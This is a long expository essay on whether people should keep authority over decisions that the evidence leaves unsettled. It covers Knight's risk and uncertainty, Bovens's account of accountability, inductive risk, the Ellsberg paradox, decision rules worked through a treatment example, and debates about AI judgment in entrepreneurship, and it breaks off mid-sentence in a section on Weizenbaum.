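# Human Authority over Uncertain Decisions and Accountability for Automated Ones

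## The argument for human decision-makers and the terms it uses

Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what a person or an organisation will do, including the power to refuse or reverse a recommendation. A doctor who chooses a treatment has it, and so does a loan officer who turns down an application. Computer systems now make recommendations, and sometimes final decisions, in medicine, lending, law enforcement and company management. A common argument is that people should keep decision authority wherever the evidence needed to settle a matter is missing, because someone has to weigh the doubts and answer for the choice if it turns out badly. The argument's terms come from economics, political science, law and philosophy, and writers in these fields do not always use them the same way.

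Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hypothetical hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail. Heavy fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is approaching. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, look for higher ground, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, but each of these takes time. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is shorter, but it has no trees, so the hiker finds no shelter when the rain gets heavier, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was correct about distance, but knowing the length of a path is not enough to decide how much distance to trade for shelter.

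### The IBM line and the four premises

The popular form of the argument is a line in capital letters on a photographed sheet of paper. It starts from the premise that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that only people should take the decisions of managers. People usually attribute it to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet of February 2017, whose poster identified the page as internal IBM training material from 1979. Someone had reportedly found it among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find the training material, though branch offices apparently often produced documents that nobody archived.

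Sources describe the lost document differently. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, refers to a presentation slide, while Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, attributes the slogan to a training manual. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, says the slogan is hard to trace definitively. The document may well be genuine, but a photograph of one page is poor evidence of what IBM as a company believed in 1979.

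Whatever its origin, the line is incomplete as an argument. It contains no reason why only those who can answer for a decision may make it, and no mention of missing evidence. A fuller version has four premises:

1. The available evidence does not settle some decisions.
2. To settle them, someone has to weigh the doubts.
3. Whoever weighs the doubts must be able to explain the choice to a competent forum after a bad outcome.
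4. Machines cannot do this.

The conclusion is that people must keep authority over uncertain decisions. A forum here is the person or body to whom the decision-maker owes an account, such as a court, a regulator or a panel of colleagues.

Current defences tend to focus on one part of the argument. In IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, says that "the only accountable entity is the human being", which is close to the claim about machines in premise 4. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defends the argument's conclusion, saying that people should have final authority over crucial choices, especially where life safety or social justice is at stake, and must be able to reject or alter a system's output.

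A reader can accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion, which follows only if whoever answers for a decision must also make it. In organisations, these are often different people. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for decisions that civil servants made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, notes that under present governance rules responsibility for an AI system's risks attaches to a named natural or legal person, and a legal person can be a company. The paper treats this as a legal arrangement that a jurisdiction could change, not as a fact about human nature. Under such an arrangement, a company could answer for a decision that a machine made.

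Defenders of human authority reply, with support from the same paper, that accountability requires a person with real authority over the system and the information, competence and time to use that authority. Without such a person, someone may take the blame for a choice they had no power to influence. Philosophers call a related worry the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

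### Risk, uncertainty and evidence that comes too late

The claim that evidence leaves some decisions unsettled usually rests on a distinction from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for doubt that can be measured and "uncertainty" for doubt that cannot. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer with records of many thousands of similar houses faces risk because it knows roughly how many will burn next year, though not which ones, and can treat the losses as a cost. Under uncertainty, no such group exists because the situation is too nearly unique. For example, a manufacturer considering a new product has to estimate both what the factory will produce and what buyers will want by the time the goods are ready.

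John Maynard Keynes independently drew a similar distinction in the same year as Knight. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, defends the distinction against what he describes as a standard view in economics, arguing that people can sometimes list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

Knight himself put limits on the distinction. He thought that when someone faces a single isolated case, they act the same way whether or not the doubt is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like a chance of so many successes in so many trials, then acts on it as on any other probability. Knight added that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common element. If he was right, a bank that decides a hundred thousand small loans a year is much more like the insurer than the manufacturer, and the case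 for individual judgment over machines is stronger for rare decisions than for frequent ones.

Knight also did not think that people were good at assessing their own judgment. He observed that their confidence in it is largely independent of its worth, and that they believe in their own luck especially strongly when the doubt concerns their own abilities. The fact that a decision calls for judgment therefore does not prove that a person will judge it well.

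Later writers define "uncertainty" differently, which makes their claims about it hard to compare. Benk and Sokol reserve the word for ill-defined situations in which the possible states and consequences are unknowable, and use "ambiguity" where probabilities are unknown but could in principle be found out. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on the risks of the most advanced AI systems, keeps Knight's term for events that one can list but not assign probabilities to, and adds John Kay and Mervyn King's phrase "radical uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), "Knightian" refers to doubt about the precision of one's own prior, the estimate one starts from. A system that copes well with one of these conditions may cope badly with another. From here on, "uncertainty" has Knight's sense, which is the simplest.

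Whether or not doubt is measurable, more information may or may not reduce it before the decision is due. The insurer knows the probabilities but still cannot find out which house will burn, while the manufacturer, who knows none, might learn some from a trial sale in one town. Missing evidence is information that one knows to be absent and that would reduce reasonable doubt if one had it. Its practical importance depends on when it could arrive.

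Sometimes the missing evidence could arrive before the deadline. It may then be sensible to get it first, if the information is worth the delay, and the decision does not yet count as one that the evidence leaves open. In other cases, the evidence will be available only after the deadline. Waiting for it is then also a choice, with its own risks.

Some evidence also becomes available only after a person has made the choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience, in which some experiences give a person knowledge that was unavailable beforehand, and some change the preferences by which the person would have judged them. A model can estimate an applicant's chance of getting into a university or of finding a job afterwards, but it cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who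 lives that life. Better prediction would leave fewer decisions in which the evidence comes too late, because a good forecast provides some of it early, but it would help far less with the kind of choice Paul describes. A human adviser cannot supply the missing experience either, so this limit is not specific to machines.

### Accountability

The claim that a decision-maker must be able to explain a choice depends on the meaning of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposed a narrow meaning. Accountability in this sense is a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present. The consequences may be formal, such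 as a fine or disciplinary action, or informal, such as bad publicity. The forum need not impose any, but the possibility that the actor will face them distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information.

Several neighbouring ideas fall outside this definition:

- Causal responsibility belongs to anything that contributed to an outcome. The wet ground contributed to the hiker's injury, and so did the tool's recommendation, but neither owes anybody an explanation.
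- Legal liability is exposure to a legal consequence such as damages. A court may attach it to an actor after hearing a full account, but under rules of strict liability a manufacturer can owe compensation however well it explains its conduct.
- Transparency makes information available. Bovens regards it as a precondition of accountability that falls short of the thing itself, because open files do not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them.

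Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and warns that an official may face several with conflicting criteria at once. The professional forum matters most for the argument about missing evidence because it can apply a peer standard, which tests whether competent colleagues could have defended the decision based on what was known at the time.

The actor in Bovens's definition can be an organisation as well as an individual. This is partly a response to what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum may hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the proportionate approach the most morally adequate, and it is the one that requires the forum to find out who did what.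 Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed about AI errors, fears that when accountability is spread across an organisation, often no one is held accountable.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this in decisions about the most advanced AI systems. Before anyone acts on such a decision, a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The record would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning, and the outcome would be added later. A supervisor would read the full record and the public only a summary, so the supervisor is the main forum. The scheme requires a human name on each decision to release or scale up a system, but this does not put a human name on every decision the system then makes.

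Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition with the machine itself as the actor, and finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. He goes on to explore ways to improve matters, which suggests he thinks design and institutions could reduce this incapacity. That is a weaker claim than the "never" of the IBM line.

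Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, rejects the line altogether. Engineers can watch a computer constantly, find its faults and rewrite it, which would be monstrous to do to an employee. He sees social punishment as only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. He wrote partly in response to a driverless Waymo car running over a cat in San Francisco, and he roughly estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave the scene, whereas anyone can see that a Waymo car belongs to Waymo.

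Much of what Masley describes is control, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because people can direct conduct through orders, incentives or redesign without anyone having to justify anything to a forum. Masley's point about the visible company does concern accountability. Waymo can explain itself and face consequences for a bad explanation, so it meets Bovens's definition even if the car does not.

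A reader's reply to Masley's essay sets out what remains of the claim about machines. The reader argues that a driver explaining an accident may partly reconstruct the memory but still draws on thinking that took place, whereas an AI system would generate a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation. The reader wants an aligned explanation, one whose stated reasons are the reasons that produced the decision. This argument relies on the assumption that people can usually provide one, which needs testing as much as the claim about machines does.

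### Three arrangements of people and machines

Keeping decision authority with people can mean different things, depending on how an organisation combines them with a system. A bank that uses software to assess loan applications has three main options. The system may advise a loan officer, who reads its score, and nothing happens until the officer decides. The system may decide subject to human review, so that its refusal stands unless an officer changes it, before or after the letter goes out. Or the system may decide alone, and then no officer can inspect and change the individual refusal. When a reviewer departs from the system's recommendation, the change is called an override.

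*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a version of decision subject to review in which people accept a demonstrably reliable system's recommendations by default, and a human arbiter steps in when there are signs that the system has made a mistake or is working outside its domain. Other classifications do not match this one exactly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) has a category for joint decisions, in which people and the system act as co-agents rather than one checking the other's output. *Human-controllable AI* ties the choice of arrangement to the stakes. A system may propose decisions under compulsory supervision in tasks such as content moderation, but for surgical robots and autonomous weapons it should serve only as a support tool.

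Benk and Sokol argue that when a tool offers a single output that the user can only accept or dismiss, the AI in effect makes the choice, even if the decision is officially the user's. The term "automated decision" therefore covers any decision whose content a computer system determines, including one that a person formally approves.

A system that decides alone still operates on terms that people set. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of an automatic watchdog that can halt another system without a person triggering it. Someone must still be responsible for the decision to trust the watchdog and for setting its thresholds. People can exercise authority through a decision rule, a stated procedure for choosing based on evidence and possible losses, such as "act if the probability exceeds 20%". Much of the disagreement about human authority is over whether controlling the rule is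 enough or a person must also be able to decide the particular case.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Philosophical and decision-theoretic arguments are most directly relevant to whether evidence can leave a choice unsettled and whether a rule written in advance could do the weighing. Experiments and field data can then show whether people, machines or human reviewers do it more accurately in uncertain cases. These results count for or against having a person do the weighing, but greater accuracy does not necessarily make a decision-maker able to answer for the decision.

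The demand for an explanation after a bad outcome is a norm, so no experiment can establish it. Legal and professional rules show how far courts and professions impose it, and on whom. The norm depends on a forum being able to judge a decision fairly once it knows the outcome, and experiments test this by asking people to judge decisions whose outcomes they have been told.

Tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones bear directly on the claim that machines cannot give such an account, provided that researchers put people to a comparable test. Rules that make organisations answer for automated decisions and case reports of harm both bear on the further step from accountability to decision authority. Case reports can show whether anyone had the power to stop a decision and whether anyone explained it afterwards, but they cannot show how common such failures are.

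## Arguments that missing evidence leaves a choice to judgment

The first two premises of the argument for human authority are that the evidence leaves some decisions unsettled and that someone must then weigh the doubts. Most of the classic arguments for these premises come from economists and philosophers who were writing about people, before anyone could seriously propose letting a computer make such decisions. Some of those arguments apply equally well to machines.

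### Missing information and the single case

In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Amar Bhidé (2025) tries to update Knight's idea of uncertainty. He treats uncertainty as a state of mind, doubt about what is or could be, and concentrates on reasonable doubts that come from missing evidence. A doctor who lacks a blood test result is less sure of a diagnosis than one who has it, even if neither can put a number on the difference. Bhidé regards such doubt as routine, and he questions the phrase "radical uncertainty" because it suggests an exceptional condition.

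The information that would help depends on the question. Bhidé distinguishes distributional questions, which are about a group of cases, such as how many days it will rain next month, from one-offs, which are about a single case, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Statistics are best for distributional questions. For example, a regulator learns more about a drug from a trial on thousands of patients than from one on a few volunteers, even though the larger trial ignores most of what is particular to each patient.

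A detective investigating a murder needs different kinds of evidence. A few fingerprints and the suspect's DNA may be more persuasive than many fingerprints alone. Testimony from a witness who heard the suspect threaten the victim is stronger evidence than how often drug users in general commit homicide, even if the suspect uses drugs.

People usually combine such mixed evidence into an account that makes sense of it, which others then judge by its plausibility. Bhidé takes this idea from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who called it the narrative mode of thought. People fill gaps in the account from memory and background beliefs. Because these differ, careful and honest people can reach different opinions from the same evidence.

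Bhidé's example is the cause of stomach ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients and concluded that it caused the disease. Sceptics thought it merely infected people who already had ulcers, since doctors "knew" that stress, diet and smoking were to blame. In *The Case for Widening*, the closing chapter of his book, Bhidé adds that when they presented their first findings in 1982, the standard teaching was that nothing grows in the stomach. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

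The ulcer case is good evidence that facts can leave honest experts divided, but weaker support for trusting expert judgment, because most of the experts were wrong and more evidence changed their minds. The murder and the drug trial suggest a clearer difference between one-off and distributional questions than there is. A hospital can group one patient with five hundred similar ones, much as Knight described, so the person who frames the question partly decides which kind of evidence counts.

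*Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty*, a post in the online newsletter *Judgment Calls*, goes further and treats uncertainty as a property of groups. In its account, people face risk if they agree on the future possibilities and can agree to act on them, and uncertainty if they cannot agree. This fits Bhidé's interest in honest disagreement, but it oddly implies that ten investors who all adopted the same software's forecast would move from uncertainty to risk without learning anything new about the world.

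The doctor without the blood test lacks what John Maynard Keynes called weight. In 1921 he distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared an urn known to hold black and white balls in equal numbers with an urn in which the proportion is unknown. He put the chance of drawing a white ball at one half in both cases, but the estimate for the known urn has more weight. Bhidé sees the same thing in criminal trials, where a lack of forensic evidence leaves more room for reasonable doubt even though no one calculates a probability.

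If more evidence always adds weight, a decision-maker needs a way to know when to stop collecting it, and Keynes could find no clear principle for this. Bhidé, adapting an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, answers that organisations have routines. An investigator stops when the evidence reaches a satisfactory level, or when a standard investigation shows that it can't. The level varies with the stakes, so a criminal court demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a traffic judge can fine a driver on cursory evidence. People write these routines before a particular case arises, so even where only people decide, they do part of the weighing in advance.

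### Questions that no evidence could settle

In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, the physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster (1991) wrote, "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two has a fixed answer once one accepts the rules of arithmetic, so working it out involves no choice. He put famous unsolved problems of mathematics in the same class, however long a solution might take, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later.

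Von Foerster considers other questions, such as how the universe began, undecidable because no framework compels an answer. People are therefore free to choose an answer, and this freedom makes them responsible for their choice.

Most decisions with missing evidence are not undecidable in this sense. Whether a patient has a disease is a factual question that a good enough test would settle, even if the result would come too late. Von Foerster's claim applies better to how bad a needless treatment is compared with a missed illness, which no test can measure.

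Von Foerster held that the choice of framework already settles a decidable question. This suggests that when an organisation uses a computer to decide, its free choice lies in fixing the system's data, costs and decision rule, because the output follows from them. By "we", von Foerster meant human beings, but he did not argue that only humans could make such a choice. He was more worried about people who avoid responsibility for their choices. In a hierarchy, everyone can say that they were told to do it, and politicians like to say that they had no choice. Adding a person to a chain of decisions therefore does not ensure that anyone in it accepts responsibility.

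### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a more exact argument that facts alone cannot settle what to accept. Philosophers now call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. It runs as follows:

1. No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
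3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgment.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so a scientist should demand much more evidence before accepting the hypothesis about the drug.

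Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on the number. He added that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake may be more serious in some than in others, so the scientist has no single measure of seriousness to apply. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He thought that anyone who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that believing a hypothesis to a certain degree is different from accepting a statement about that degree.

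Jeffrey's reply leaves the value judgment to whoever has to act. A laboratory can report a 30% chance of disease, but the doctor must still decide whether 30% is enough to start treatment. Rudner was therefore right about the person who acts. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, because one laboratory can serve several clinics that set different thresholds. A bank relies on the same division when it buys a credit score and chooses its own cut-off.

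The division works less well if the evidence does not support a single number. A laboratory that knows only that the probability is between 5% and 30% can choose one figure to report, and that choice may determine what the doctor does. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* similarly warns that AI can make a deeply uncertain future look like an ordinary forecasting problem by attaching a score to it. The paper also points out that designers make a value judgment earlier, when they choose what the system will estimate. They may use predicted cost to represent a person's need, or a score to represent merit. Jeffrey's scientist, who reports probabilities and leaves the values to others, therefore usually works with a definition of the outcome that already reflects some values.

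### Whether a rational person always has a probability

Many economists would deny that a range of probabilities leaves a choice to judgment. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 argued that a rational agent can always assign probabilities, even to an event that has never happened. A questioner can find a doctor's probability that a patient has a disease by offering a choice between two bets with the same prize. The doctor wins the first bet if the patient has the disease and the second if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The questioner changes the number of red balls until the doctor no longer prefers either bet. If this happens at 20 red balls, the doctor's probability is 0.2.

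Ramsey also argued for keeping such probabilities consistent, because inconsistent ones can lead a person to accept bets that together lose for certain. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. This person spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whatever the weather. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Savage proved more generally that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximising expected benefit with a single set of probabilities.

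Bhidé sees no evidence that people who do not estimate probabilities behave as if they did, or that imaginary bettors bankrupt them for failing to do so. He also considers "a 90% chance" little more than a figure of speech in most conversations. Because these are observations about how people behave, Savage's defenders can accept them and still maintain that a rational person would do better.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 counterexample is harder to dismiss because the people who contradict the theory in it seem to have a good reason. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and can win $100 on the following bets:

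| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown number) | Yellow (unknown number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B because they know that 30 balls are red. Many of the same people choose D over C because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. No single probability for black can explain both choices. People who choose A over B must think red is more likely than black, so they must put the probability of black below one third. If they also choose D over C, they must think black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. Yellow is included in both C and D, so they must think black is more likely than red and put the probability of black above one third.

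People who choose A and D prefer the bets whose chances they know, which have more weight in Keynes's sense. Ellsberg reported informal responses, mostly from colleagues, rather than a controlled experiment. He found that some people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after thinking through the conflict with the theory. Researchers have since repeated and extended the result. In Bhidé's summary, most people favour the option with more information, while some favour the one with less.

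Ellsberg showed that reasonable people care about missing information, but he did not prove that they should, and a follower of Savage can call the preference for A and D a mistake. Philosophers call this defence of personal probabilities the Bayesian reply. Even if it is right, evidence does not settle every decision, because consistency rules out some combinations of probabilities but does not determine which probabilities a person should start with. When the evidence is thin, one doctor may put a patient's chance of disease at 0.1 and another at 0.25 on the same evidence, and both can be consistent. If the threshold for treatment is 0.2, only the second doctor will treat the patient.

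Decisions are also difficult when nobody can list the possibilities. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) examines standard economic models in which a person has a complete and final list of the possible states relevant to a decision. In a system that keeps producing novelty, people sometimes have to replace the theory they used to describe the possibilities. For example, a doctor who sees the first patient with an undescribed disease can reserve some probability for "something else", but cannot say what each treatment would do in that case. A computer working from the same list would have the same problem.

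### One patient under different decision rules

Evidence can leave much undecided even when the possible outcomes and their harms are clear. For example, a doctor must decide today whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient counts as 1 unit of harm, which covers side effects, expense and distress. Failing to treat a sick patient counts as 4 units, and either correct decision counts as 0. These figures already contain a value judgment of Rudner's kind, that a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless treatment.

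Suppose first that the doctor knows the probability of disease, *p*. Treating causes a loss of 1 if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 1 − *p*. Not treating causes a loss of 4 if the patient is sick, so its expected loss is 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the doctor should treat if *p* is above 0.2 and not if it is below.

Now suppose the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.30. The threshold lies inside this range, so the evidence does not determine which option has the lower expected loss. The table gives each option's expected loss at several probabilities, along with its regret, which is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best option at the same probability.

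| Probability of disease | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if not treated | Regret from treating | Regret from not treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.175 (midpoint) | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.20 (threshold) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Three well-known decision rules give the following results:

- **Minimise the worst expected loss.** Treatment does worst at the bottom of the range, where the patient is probably healthy and the expected loss is 0.95. Not treating does worst at the top, with an expected loss of 1.20. Since 0.95 is smaller, the doctor treats.
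- **Use the midpoint.** At 0.175 the expected loss is 0.825 with treatment and 0.70 without it, so the doctor does not treat.
- **Minimise the greatest regret.** The greatest regret from treating is 0.75, at the bottom of the range. The greatest regret from not treating is 0.50, at the top. The doctor does not treat.

In this example, the regret rule always agrees with the midpoint rule, so the two should not be counted as two votes to one. If the range runs from *a* to *b* and contains the threshold, the greatest regret from treating is 1 − 5*a* and the greatest regret from not treating is 5*b* − 1. Treatment has the smaller regret exactly when *a* + *b* is more than 0.4, which means the midpoint is above 0.2.

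A cruder cautious rule, maximin, ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 1 if the doctor treats and 4 if the doctor doesn't, so the doctor treats. Maximin is easy to apply when nobody knows the probabilities, and Sunstein notes how tempting it is for regulators under Knightian uncertainty. But under maximin the doctor would also treat a patient whose chance of disease was one in a million. Using the worst expected loss within a range of probabilities at least takes account of what the evidence has ruled out.

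The weight given to each error matters as much as the rule. If failing to treat a sick patient is given a weight of 5 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.167. This is below the midpoint, so all three rules in the list lead to treatment. Two doctors who use the same rule and the same evidence can therefore disagree because one thinks a missed illness is slightly worse than the other does.

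Better evidence could remove the disagreement between the rules. Treating and not treating each have an expected loss of at least 0.20 at every probability in the range the evidence allows. A perfectly accurate blood test would therefore be better than either option throughout that range if the loss from testing, including any harm from the delay, were below 0.20. Real tests make mistakes, so the loss from using them would have to be lower still for them to be worthwhile. The choice of rule matters most when more evidence would arrive too late, involve too much loss to obtain or be too poor to help.

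### Choosing the rule and deciding the case

A simple spreadsheet could apply any of these rules, but arithmetic can't determine which rule to use. Someone has to choose the rule, decide how bad each outcome would be, and judge which probabilities the evidence supports. The example therefore supports the premise about weighing doubts only in a limited form, because it doesn't show that a person must decide each case. A hospital could make these choices once and have software apply them to ten thousand patients.

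The best reply is that new one-off cases keep reopening the choice. The next patient may have just returned from a country where the disease is common, so the range of 0.05 to 0.30 no longer applies. Another may take a medicine that makes the treatment dangerous, so the harm from needless treatment is far greater than 1. The hospital can add exceptions for travel and for medicines, but each exception covers only a type of case that somebody thought of. Bhidé does not believe that useful universal rules for managing real-world uncertainty are possible. On this view, the choice of a rule is never final, and deciding whether the rule fits a patient again requires judgment.

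This reply is weaker for frequent, similar cases, where the hospital can apply its rule by default and send unusual patients to a doctor. Someone or something must still recognise which patients are unusual. Whether doctors do this better than software is a question about accuracy, which philosophical argument cannot settle.

A rule that seems to be working may also need revisiting, because following it can prevent people from learning whether it is right. *The Learning Trap*, an online forum post, describes simulated agents that had only ranges of probabilities. One agent kept to the status quo whenever its ranges were too wide to show that acting was better. It never acted in 300 runs, so its ranges stayed wide. An agent with the same ranges that simply picked an option did as well as one with exact probabilities. In single decisions without feedback, however, best guesses did no better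 than coin flips. A simulation in a forum post is weak evidence about hospitals, but the mechanism is plausible, since doctors who never treat in doubtful cases will learn little about how such patients respond to treatment.

Human judgment and mechanical rules differ less in practice than the argument for human authority suggests. In *The Case for Widening*, Bhidé observes that public funding agencies cannot place big bets on hunches because their legitimacy depends on structured, defensible reviews. He thinks funding for large scientific projects therefore follows the consensus of researchers and is biased against renegade ideas. People who expect to explain their decisions have a reason to adopt procedures, which leave less room for the personal judgment that was supposed to justify putting people in charge.

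### The dispute over judgment in business

If someone must keep choosing rules and noticing when they fail, a machine might do that too. Entrepreneurship researchers have argued about this since late 2023, because Knight's standard example of someone acting under uncertainty is a person starting a business.

In *Are the Futures Computable?* (2025, first appeared December 2023), Townsend, Hunt and colleagues accept that AI can help entrepreneurs predict, but argue that its value depends on how well it handles four connected problems: people lack relevant knowledge (actor ignorance), the present does not fix the future (practical indeterminism), people do new things (agentic novelty), and competitors react to one another (competitive recursion). They also identify areas of "computational irreducibility", where the only way to find out the result of a process is to let it run.

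These problems are real, but most of them limit people too. Like a computer, an entrepreneur cannot see in advance how competitors will react. In *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, the same research group (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) concludes that Knight's idea of uncertainty combines an unpredictable world, partial knowledge and the subjective beliefs of the person who acts. The world is equally unpredictable for people and machines, so a case for keeping people in charge would have to show that their partial knowledge or their beliefs serve them better than a machine's would. Bhidé finds it hard to imagine AI taming even the "banal uncertainties" that frustrate human intelligence, but this gives no reason to expect more from people.

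Stratos Ramoglou, who studies entrepreneurship at the University of Bristol, has argued the other side most persistently, though his position is mixed. *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) is a commentary on the Townsend paper. In later work, Ramoglou and others assign different tasks to people and machines.

In *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?* (Journal of Management Studies), Ramoglou, Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin argue that generative AI makes uncertainty worse by producing an endless supply of convincing business ideas. They imagine an entrepreneur who spends a year and all their savings on a health supplement because an AI system found a gap in the market that never existed. The paper recommends rules of thumb for eliminating bad ideas, since nobody can know for certain that an opportunity is real until the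 business succeeds. It says entrepreneurs should lead this work because people have "a more realistic sense of possibility". This reason for human leadership is a claim about ability, and the paper suggests testing its model in live experiments.

Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?*, are more optimistic about machines. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing to argue that thinking is largely a matter of using language well, so skill with language may be enough for tasks that require judgment. In one study, a language model combined expert rhetorical techniques to write accounts of a business for its stakeholders, the people whose support it needs. In an experiment, several rounds of revision guided by stakeholders measurably improved how well the accounts suited different priorities.

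This result matters for Bhidé's theory because he thinks people settle doubts about one-off cases by exchanging plausible accounts of what might happen. If a machine can write such accounts well, it can take part in the process he contrasts with statistics. But the experiment measured how well an account suited its audience, and a persuasive account of a bad business may lose more money than a dull account would. The experiment leaves open whether the model could have identified which businesses deserved support.

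The most dismissive view of human exceptionalism comes from *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026). The title alludes to the "God of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not, suggesting that defenders of human judgment keep redefining it as whatever machines cannot yet do. The paper tries to make the claim that AI lacks entrepreneurial judgment testable, and concludes that by any testable standard the claim "is in the process of being falsified". It connects judgment with the economist George Stigler's theory of search, in which a buyer keeps looking for a better price until looking further is no longer worthwhile. It also compares the architecture of language models to a constrained maximisation problem, where the aim is to get the most of something within fixed limits.

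Somebody has to specify what the system should maximise, which weakens that comparison as an argument for machines. Peter Klein, an economist of entrepreneurship, defends human judgment on this ground in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026). He distinguishes derived judgment, which works towards goals others have set, from original judgment, which sets the goals and accepts responsibility for the outcome. Klein thinks AI is excellent at derived judgment but cannot originate the goals its calculations serve.

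Even if Klein is right about AI, his distinction between original and derived judgment does not justify his advice that final decisions should always rest with people. Most employees exercise derived judgment most of the time. A loan officer works towards goals that the bank sets, and a doctor applies treatment guidelines that other doctors wrote. If people must keep only original judgment, a bank's directors could set the goals and let software decide individual loans.

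Klein has a more practical reason for letting people decide individual cases. Managers learn judgment by facing ambiguous situations, making choices that matter and seeing what happens. When software takes over routine work, fewer people get this practice, and only a shrinking group of senior leaders has good judgment. He presents this as a paradox of automation but does not measure how quickly it happens. If it does happen, a hospital that lets software decide every ordinary case may eventually have nobody experienced enough to notice that the software's decision rule no longer fits the hospital's patients.

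## Arguments about who may hold decision authority

Even if machines could choose and revise decision rules well, there might be reasons to keep some decisions for people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument of this kind in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was troubled that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In the book he separated deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can program, from choosing, which comes from judgment and takes in things that calculation leaves out, such as emotion. Von Foerster used the words almost the other way round, keeping "decide" for questions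 that no calculation can settle.

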